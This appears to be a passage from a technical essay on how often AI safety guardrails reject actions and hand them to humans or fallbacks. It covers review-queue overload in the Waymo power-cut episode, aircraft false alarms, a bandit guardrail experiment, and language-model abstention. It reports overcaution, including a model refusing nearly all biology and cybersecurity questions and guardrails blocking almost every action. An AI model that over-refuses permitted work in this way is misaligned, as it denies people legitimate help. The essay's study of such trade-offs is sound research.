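|---|---|---|
| 11 | 68% | 2 minutes |
| 12 | 45% | 40 seconds |
| 14 | 17% | 8 seconds |

With 14 people, the wait is short, but answering still takes three minutes. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 3.6 kilometres in that time.

The assumption of independence matters because inference often fails for a reason that many cases share, such as a bad software update or a storm. If the escalation rate rises from 2% to 20% for one hour, 2,000 requests arrive and 14 people answer 280 of them. The other 1,720 are still waiting at the end of the hour, and the last in line will wait about six hours. Even if the rate then returns to 2%, the team needs more than 21 hours to clear the backlog.

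A stricter check can do harm by lengthening the queue for human review. Each extra false rejection takes three minutes of a reviewer's time, which may delay a real emergency further down the list. Tired reviewers may also give worse answers. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person's accuracy as a function of how much work they have already done, and limits that workload.

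*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out when a language model should pass a question to experts, given how many questions are already waiting for them. In this setup, the experts are always right but can handle only so many questions at a time. The best rule compares the expected loss from a wrong answer with the loss from a review, including the delay to other questions.

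Suppose the penalty is 100 for a wrong answer, 5 for a review, and 1 per round for each waiting question, and the experts finish one review in half of the rounds. Under the rule, the system defers the last question of the day if the chance of error is above 6% when the queue is empty, above 24% when nine questions are waiting, and above 84% when 39 are. If the queue is full, the system has to give its own answer.

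Going ahead with a doubtful action when the review queue is full is sensible for a help desk. In a safety system, it would mean that more doubtful actions go ahead as the reviewers get busier, and a shared failure would make them busy just when the system's own judgement was at its worst. When the queue is full, a safety system should use another fallback instead.

Saketos and colleagues also address the problem that the system gets feedback on its accuracy only when it defers. If it starts out too confident about some type of question, it stops deferring those questions and never gets the feedback that would correct the error. Their algorithm therefore uses a cautiously low estimate of the system's accuracy until it has enough reviews, so it defers more often at the beginning.

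### San Francisco, December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected up to 130,000 customers and describes videos of driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo gives its own account in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many cars asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up. The delayed answers added to the existing congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

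Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. He said driverless cars generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure, and called the episode an "operational management failure". Each car did roughly what its designers intended, but the assumption that only a few would need help at the same time was wrong.

The waiting also caused harm. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, officials heard at a later hearing that at least three Waymo cars had directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. Waymo said the surge had also slowed its answers on the hotline for emergency crews.

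Some of the taxis were blocking one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society comments that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. A worker who answers requests in the order they arrive might spend three minutes on a car that can't move until the one in front does.

After the Cruise collision, staying still and waiting for a remote operator would probably have been safer. But during the power cut, the stopped cars were the hazard, and each additional one made it worse. A value of w measured on one stopped car in light traffic would have been far too low when many cars were stopped across the city.

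Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests. It introduced the confirmation checks early on, out of caution, and says that they worked during smaller power cuts. Its cars now receive information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This information gives the car better evidence, since it helps explain why a signal is dark. But the change also removes a human check from some crossings, where a remote worker can no longer catch the car's mistakes.

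Another remedy would be to combine requests. Much the same question came up at thousands of crossings that day, and one person could have answered part of it for a whole district by confirming that the lights were out. The workers would then have had time for unusual junctions, such as those where a police officer was directing traffic. But a mistake in the shared answer would affect every car that used it.

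A worker's answer can go out of date, for example if a cyclist enters the junction two seconds later, so the taxi has to check again before it moves. Each request also needs a time limit, and the taxi needs somewhere safe to wait, so it has to ask before it enters the junction, while it can still pull over.

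## How often would rejection fire?

The number of people needed to answer a system's requests for help depends on how many actions its checks reject. Nobody appears to have published that number for a deployed AI system that checks its own posterior before it acts. The evidence comes from related cases, namely aircraft collision-avoidance software, a simulated guardrail, collections of statistical problems, and language models that can decline to answer. Rejection rates in these cases range from well under 1% to nearly 100%, and much of the difference is due to how common real failures are.

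### Rare failures and false alarms

Suppose 0.1% of a system's posteriors are unsound. Its checks catch 90% of these, and they also reject 2% of sound posteriors. Leaving aside actions whose estimated harm is too high, 100,000 decisions would turn out like this:

| Posterior | Decisions | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Sound | 99,900 | 1,998 | 97,902 |
| All | 100,000 | 2,088 | 97,912 |

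The checks reject 2.1% of decisions, and only 4% of those rejections are warranted. Sound posteriors outnumber unsound ones by 999 to one, so wrongly rejecting even a small share of the sound ones produces most of the rejections. Screening for a rare disease has the same problem.

A rate of 2.1% may seem low, but many tasks involve a long series of decisions. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one rejection in 100 is

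1 − (1 − 0.0209)^100 ≈ 88%

The next table varies the two assumptions that matter most. The checks still catch 90% of unsound posteriors in every row.

| Unsound posteriors | Sound posteriors rejected | Decisions rejected | Rejections that are warranted | At least one rejection in 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 2.1% | 4% | 88% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 15% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 47% | 17% |
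| 5% | 2% | 6.4% | 70% | 99.9% |

Even with no false rejections, the checks in the first row would reject 0.09% of decisions, so an agent would have a 59% chance of at least one rejection during a 1,000-step task. To finish nine out of ten such tasks without interruption, it would need a total rejection rate of about one in 9,500 decisions, which requires more reliable inference as well as more accurate checks.

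### When rejections share a cause

Rejections are unlikely to be independent. Suppose a faulty sensor makes inference difficult in one task out of 20, and the checks reject 40% of decisions in those tasks and 0.1% in the others. The average rejection rate is still 2.1%, but the chance that a 100-decision task has at least one rejection is 14%, compared with 88% if rejections were independent. The tasks with the faulty sensor average 40 rejections each and may never finish.

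In the extreme case, the system does one inference run and uses it for all 100 decisions in a task. If the run fails its checks, the system rejects all of them. A 2.1% failure rate then means that 2.1% of tasks stop completely and the rest have no rejections. A designer therefore can't work out how many people to hire from the average rate alone, since the same average could mean a steady flow of requests or a surge like the one during San Francisco's power cut.

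The checks within a rule can also raise alarms for the same reason. If a rule has five checks and each one falsely rejects 1% of sound posteriors, the combined rate is 4.9% if their errors are independent and 1% if they always coincide. Stan's guide to its warnings says that when there are divergent transitions, a high R-hat is often another symptom of the awkward geometry that caused them. Adding a divergence check to a rule that already uses R-hat may therefore cause fewer extra rejections than the check's own alarm rate suggests, and it may also catch fewer extra failures.

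### Aircraft that weren't about to crash

Some of the best data on false rejections come from aviation. NASA developed a ground collision avoidance system that takes control from a pilot who is about to fly into terrain. It has the same structure as Simplex, with the pilot as the advanced controller and an autopilot as the fallback. The system predicts the paths of three escape manoeuvres (a climbing left turn, a straight climb and a climbing right turn) and compares each with a terrain map. It takes over when even the last usable manoeuvre would pass within 50 feet of the ground.

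Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, tested a version of this system for the Cessna 172, a small private aircraft. They ran 64,493 simulations over 2,500 square miles of southern California, the southern half of it mountainous. The simulations used an autopilot that could deliberately fly the aircraft towards the ground. The system took over in 49,804 of them and prevented a crash in 98.45% of those. Many of the 771 crashes happened in mountains, near the aircraft's minimum flying speed.

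A separate test replayed recorded Cessna 172 flights from January to April 2021 to find when the system would have taken over. The recordings covered 3,377 hours in 8,241 segments, with a new segment starting whenever the signal was lost for more than 30 seconds. None of the flights ended in a collision, but the system would have taken over at least once in 34% of the segments.

The two results are compatible because the simulations tested aircraft that were heading for the ground, and real aircraft rarely are unless they are landing.

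The system activated 6,757 times in 3,377 flying hours, or two times per hour. In the simulations, it ran its check once a second. At that rate, it would have made about 12 million checks in those hours and taken over in about one of every 1,800. This is far below the 2% of decisions in the earlier example, but it was enough to affect a third of the segments.

The activations were also clustered. About 4% of segments had five or more activations each, and these segments accounted for about 43% of all activations. If activations had been independent and the segments equally long, 56% of segments would have had at least one.

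Hook and colleagues traced the most common cause to training flights. Student pilots practise "touch-and-go" landings, in which the aircraft touches the runway, or flies low over it, and climbs away. The system ignores the ground inside a rectangle around each known runway, but many activations occurred just outside these rectangles, as aircraft came in low to land. GPS errors also made some aircraft appear to have left the runway. A pilot who flew ten circuits could trigger the same false alarm several times.

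A few activations were justified, including some during a practice emergency landing away from any recorded runway. Others came from faulty recordings, in which the altitude dropped almost to zero within seconds. The recordings also lacked the aircraft's bank angle and the wind, so the researchers estimated the bank angle and ignored the wind. The rate on a real aircraft could therefore differ somewhat.

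Hook and colleagues warn that a false alarm could endanger the aircraft if it triggered an automatic manoeuvre during take-off or landing. They also cite earlier research on warning systems, which found that pilots soon ignored frequent false alarms or switched the system off. If people switched off a rejection rule for the same reason, it would no longer catch any unreliable inferences.

In most of the simulated recoveries, the aircraft cleared the ground by more than the required 50 feet, which suggests that the system often acted earlier than necessary. Hook and colleagues suggest that trading a little protection for fewer false alarms might make the system better balanced.

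### The exploding bandit

The aircraft system compares a predicted path with a map and has no posterior over theories of the world. The guardrail experiment by Bengio and colleagues has one, but its world is much simpler. It uses a bandit, a problem modelled on a slot machine with several arms that pay different amounts. There are ten arms, each with a random subset of ten possible features, and a hidden rule determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that pay, and actual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1.

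If a reward exceeds a limit of about 4.1, the average payout of the best arm, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The most profitable arms are therefore also the most dangerous, which is meant to represent a conflict between profit and safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps.

Before each step, a guardrail removes every arm whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeds the threshold C. The experiment compared four guardrails:

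| Guardrail | Harm probability that it compares with C |
|---|---|
| Cheating | The probability under the true hypothesis, which a real system wouldn't know |
| Posterior predictive | The average over the posterior |
| Cautious, designed for independent data | The probability under the one hypothesis with the highest product of posterior probability and harm |
| Cautious, designed for any data | The highest probability under any plausible hypothesis |

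The last guardrail has a setting, α, that determines how many hypotheses count as plausible. A hypothesis qualifies if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined posterior probability of itself and all more probable hypotheses. The closer α is to zero, the more hypotheses qualify.

Over 10,000 episodes, this guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to zero, and both deaths and rewards were rare. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and the bandit often exploded. With intermediate values, it performed much like the posterior predictive guardrail, sometimes a little better or worse. The guardrail for independent data was about as restrictive as the strictest settings, although the data in this experiment weren't independent.

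The first step shows why the strict settings reject so much. At that point, all 1,024 hypotheses are equally probable, and all of them count as plausible if α is below about 0.001. Under one of them, every feature adds to the reward, and an arm with five features has an average reward of 5 and an 81% chance of exploding. With C at 0.1, only arms with at most two features pass.

| Rule at the first step, with C = 0.1 | Arms that pass | Share of all arms | Chance that none of the ten passes |
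|---|---|---|---|
| Average over hypotheses | Up to four features | 38% | 1% |
| Highest harm under any hypothesis | Up to two features | 5% | 57% |

An episode ends if the guardrail rejects every arm, so more than half of the episodes under the second rule would end before the agent had done anything. The agent wouldn't do much better in the others, because an arm with two features yields little reward and provides evidence about only two of the ten unknowns. The alarming hypotheses about the other eight remain plausible, so the guardrail stays strict.

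Ending an episode does no harm in this experiment, so rejection looks safer than it would be for a car or a half-filled reactor. A permissive threshold isn't safe either. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent whose every action had a 0.1 probability of harm would have a 93% chance of dying within 25 steps.

The program could list all the hypotheses, so its posterior was exact and there were no diagnostics to fail. Every rejection came from a high harm estimate. A guardrail that relied on approximate inference would also reject actions when its diagnostics failed. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. One possible remedy they mention is to have a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour.

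### How often does inference fail its checks?

The nearest thing to a public record for diagnostics is *posteriordb*, a database of 147 posteriors for testing inference software. The posteriors come from many fields, including epidemiology and the social sciences, and Magnusson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider about a third of them easy.

The database has reference draws for only 46 of the posteriors. To qualify, a set from a Markov chain needs at least 10,000 nearly independent draws, an R-hat below 1.01 for every parameter and no divergent transitions. These requirements are much stricter than a run-time rule would be, so the other 101 aren't all failures. But some are clearly difficult. With standard settings, about a quarter of the transitions diverged for one model of hidden states, and about a fifth for two models of the Covid-19 epidemic. A rule that allows no divergences would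 reject all three.

*Preconditioning Hamiltonian Monte Carlo by minimizing Fisher Divergence* (2026) used the same database to compare samplers. It left out 11 posteriors because they were exceptionally slow, and lists 21 others that did not converge with any sampler or setting it tried. If the database still had 147 posteriors, those 21 are about 15% of the remaining 136. A system with only one sampler would fail on at least as many posteriors, and probably more. A system with a deadline might also have to reject the slow ones.

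If 15% of posteriors were unsound and the checks performed as in the first example, they would reject about 15% of decisions, and 89% of those rejections would be warranted. This result is very different from the 4% in the first example, even though the checks are equally good.

However, the share of test problems rejected isn't the rate at which a guardrail would reject decisions in use. Magnusson and colleagues favour difficult posteriors because they are more useful for developing software, while the designer of a guardrail would avoid them where possible. A guardrail would also use much the same model every day. If that model's posterior never converges, the system rejects nearly everything, and its designer will probably notice before deployment. After deployment, the rejection rate then depends on how much new data change the posterior. The workflow of Li and colleagues is more relevant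 because it applies one model to thousands of data sets. Its first check rejects about 5% of ordinary data sets by design.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports 17 fits of a model, none with divergent transitions. The highest R-hat was 1.011, for one derived quantity in one fit. A strict limit of 1.01 would reject that fit (6% of the total), although a statistician would probably accept it.

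The rejection rate also depends on how many quantities a rule checks. *Convergence fragility in probit Bayesian kernel machine regression* (2026) tested a software package for studying how mixtures of pollutants affect health. For one group of parameters, the median diagnostics were acceptable, but in many runs at least one parameter in the group failed. A rule that requires every parameter to pass will reject all those runs, including any in which the failed parameter has no effect on the harm estimate.

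The same package fixes one parameter at 1, so that parameter's R-hat and effective sample size are undefined. A rule that treats every undefined value as a failure would reject all the runs. Allowing undefined values for parameters fixed by design solves this, as long as the rule still treats them as failures for a harm estimate that is zero in every draw.

### A fallback in commercial use

Claude Fable 5, a widely used language model that Anthropic released in June 2026, has a published fallback rate, although inference diagnostics don't trigger the fallback. The system passes a message to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when it detects a potentially harmful question about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Fable 5's abilities.

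Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, quotes Anthropic as saying that the fallback takes over in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In Artificial Analysis's own tests, it took over in about 8% of tasks, mostly scientific questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that another tester, Vals AI, found the model refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity.

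The same rule therefore rarely affects an average user but makes the model almost useless to some specialists. The rejection rate also depends on whether it is measured per session or per message. If a session has 20 messages and the system flags each one independently, flagging 0.26% of messages means flagging 5% of sessions.

This fallback is also unusually mild, because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. A designer can therefore tolerate more false rejections here than in a system where each one stops a chemical plant.

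### How often do language models decline to answer?

Language models provide far more data on abstention than any other AI system. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The models have no search tools, and their instructions are to answer only if they are confident. The main score is

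100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Abstaining scores zero, so a model gains from answering only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. At launch in November 2025, three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth.

Scores have since risen considerably. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives GPT-6 Astra the top score of 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 43, in results from about September 2026. Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, so it must have got about 24% wrong (67 minus 43). It declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%. The same subtraction gives the share of wrong answers for the other models below, including two from Artificial Analysis' August results.

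| Model | Date of results | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| GPT-5, high effort | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 61% | 24% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% |

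The newer models answer many more questions correctly, but they aren't clearly better at detecting which ones they will get wrong. When Claude 4.1 Opus couldn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about half the time, compared with about 73% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 therefore abstains less often partly because it can answer more questions correctly, and partly because it guesses more often when it should abstain.

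Abstention also varies widely between sets of questions. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, one small model trained with TruthRL declined 27% of the questions in a trivia set, 49% in a set of questions people had typed into a search engine, and 80% in a third set. Across all the models and abstention training methods in the study, the share of questions answered ranged from 15% to 92%.

Most abstentions in that study were warranted, about 85% of them with a good confidence score, compared with 4% of rejections in the example of rare unsound posteriors. Small language models get many trivia questions wrong, so there are many real errors for a check to catch. The 85% figure therefore gives little reason to expect a similar rate from a check on rare failures.

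A language model's confidence only loosely resembles a posterior. The model assigns probabilities to the next token, and many different sentences can express the same answer. Semantic entropy accounts for this, but it measures only how consistently the model answers, and a model can repeat the same mistake every time. A Bayesian posterior follows from a stated prior and likelihood, so an approximation has a correct value to be compared with, but a language model's confidence in an answer does not. Further training can also change that confidence without providing any evidence about the question.

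A language model that declines a trivia question usually lacks the knowledge to answer it, whereas a failed diagnostic means that a calculation went wrong, perhaps with all the necessary evidence available. Operators can also change a language model's abstention rate by rewording its instructions or moving a threshold along its risk–coverage curve. The percentages in the table are specific to the models and instructions tested and can't be used in the arithmetic for posteriors.

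### More computation before rejecting

Some false rejections disappear if the sampler runs longer. In *Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures* (2026), three fits of a model of test results met the usual limits for R-hat and effective sample size only on the second or third attempt. A rule that allowed only one attempt would have rejected all three.

Suppose three quarters of the false rejections in the first example are due to chance, and a second run would clear nearly all of those. One retry would then reduce the share of sound posteriors that the checks reject from 2% to about 0.5%. If the second run is four times as long as the first, average computation per decision rises by only 8%, because few decisions need a second run.

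But a fresh run also makes unsound posteriors more likely to pass. If the checks miss 10% of them at each attempt, independently, they miss 19% over two attempts. Silent failures rise from 10 to 19 in every 100,000 decisions, so the retry removes most of the false alarms but nearly doubles the more dangerous error. Adding the new draws to the old ones reduces this risk, as it does when an agent resubmits an action.

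A system can also use different limits at different stages. According to Stan's guidance, an R-hat below 1.1 is often good enough early in an analysis. A guardrail could apply that limit to a short first run to decide whether to continue, then require an R-hat below 1.01 before it allows the action. Runs that fail the first check would go to the fallback sooner, which saves time.

### Better proposals

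Sometimes the difficulty comes from how the model describes its hypotheses. One of the 21 posteriors that never converged came from "eight schools", a textbook model of how much coaching improved test scores at eight schools. The unknowns are the average effect, the spread between schools, and the effect at each school. If the spread is small, all eight effects must be close to the average, so the sampler has to enter a narrow funnel, where its proposed moves often fail.

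Magnusson and colleagues obtained reference draws for this model by rewriting each school's effect as

effect = average + spread × deviation

The sampler now works with the deviations, whose prior distribution doesn't depend on the spread, and most of the funnel disappears. The posterior for the effects is unchanged, but a run that the checks would have rejected can now pass. For a guardrail designer, this kind of repair is better than relaxing a limit because it makes the inference more reliable.

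The rejection rate also depends on what the agent proposes. In the exploding bandit, the agent prefers arms with high expected rewards, which are the ones most likely to explode. Even with an accurate posterior, a guardrail will reject many proposals from an agent whose goal favors forbidden actions. Changing that goal would help more than adjusting C.

An agent can also suggest several actions. If a high harm estimate rules out one of them, the system can take another instead of using the fallback. The aircraft system similarly has three escape manoeuvres to choose from, which lets it wait longer before taking over. But alternatives don't help when a diagnostic shows that the posterior is unreliable, because all the harm estimates come from the same calculation. Proposing more actions also gives the system more chances to accept an unsafe one by mistake.

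### A narrower domain

The largest measured improvement in the aircraft study came from adding the rectangles around runways, which gave the system information about a specific situation. For March 2021, Hook and colleagues found that the rectangles reduced the number of activations from 3,482 to 1,819, and the share of segments with at least one activation from 60% to 34%. They suggest that a rule based on distance from the nearest airstrip might remove many of the remaining activations.

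The drawback of this improvement is that the system offers no protection where its alarms are switched off. Switching them off makes sense near runways, where flying close to the ground is normal. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be to skip the posterior check for actions inside a sandbox, provided the sandbox is secure.

Narrowing what the system has to reason about avoids that problem. A model of a single valve has far fewer unknowns than a model of a whole chemical plant, and importance sampling that works well with one unknown can collapse with 100. Engineers can also test a narrow system on a larger share of the situations it will encounter and use the results to set its limits.

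A narrow system has to reject requests outside its domain, so total rejections fall only if people stop sending such requests. Within its domain, the system may not need diagnostics if there are few enough hypotheses to list them all, as in the exploding bandit.
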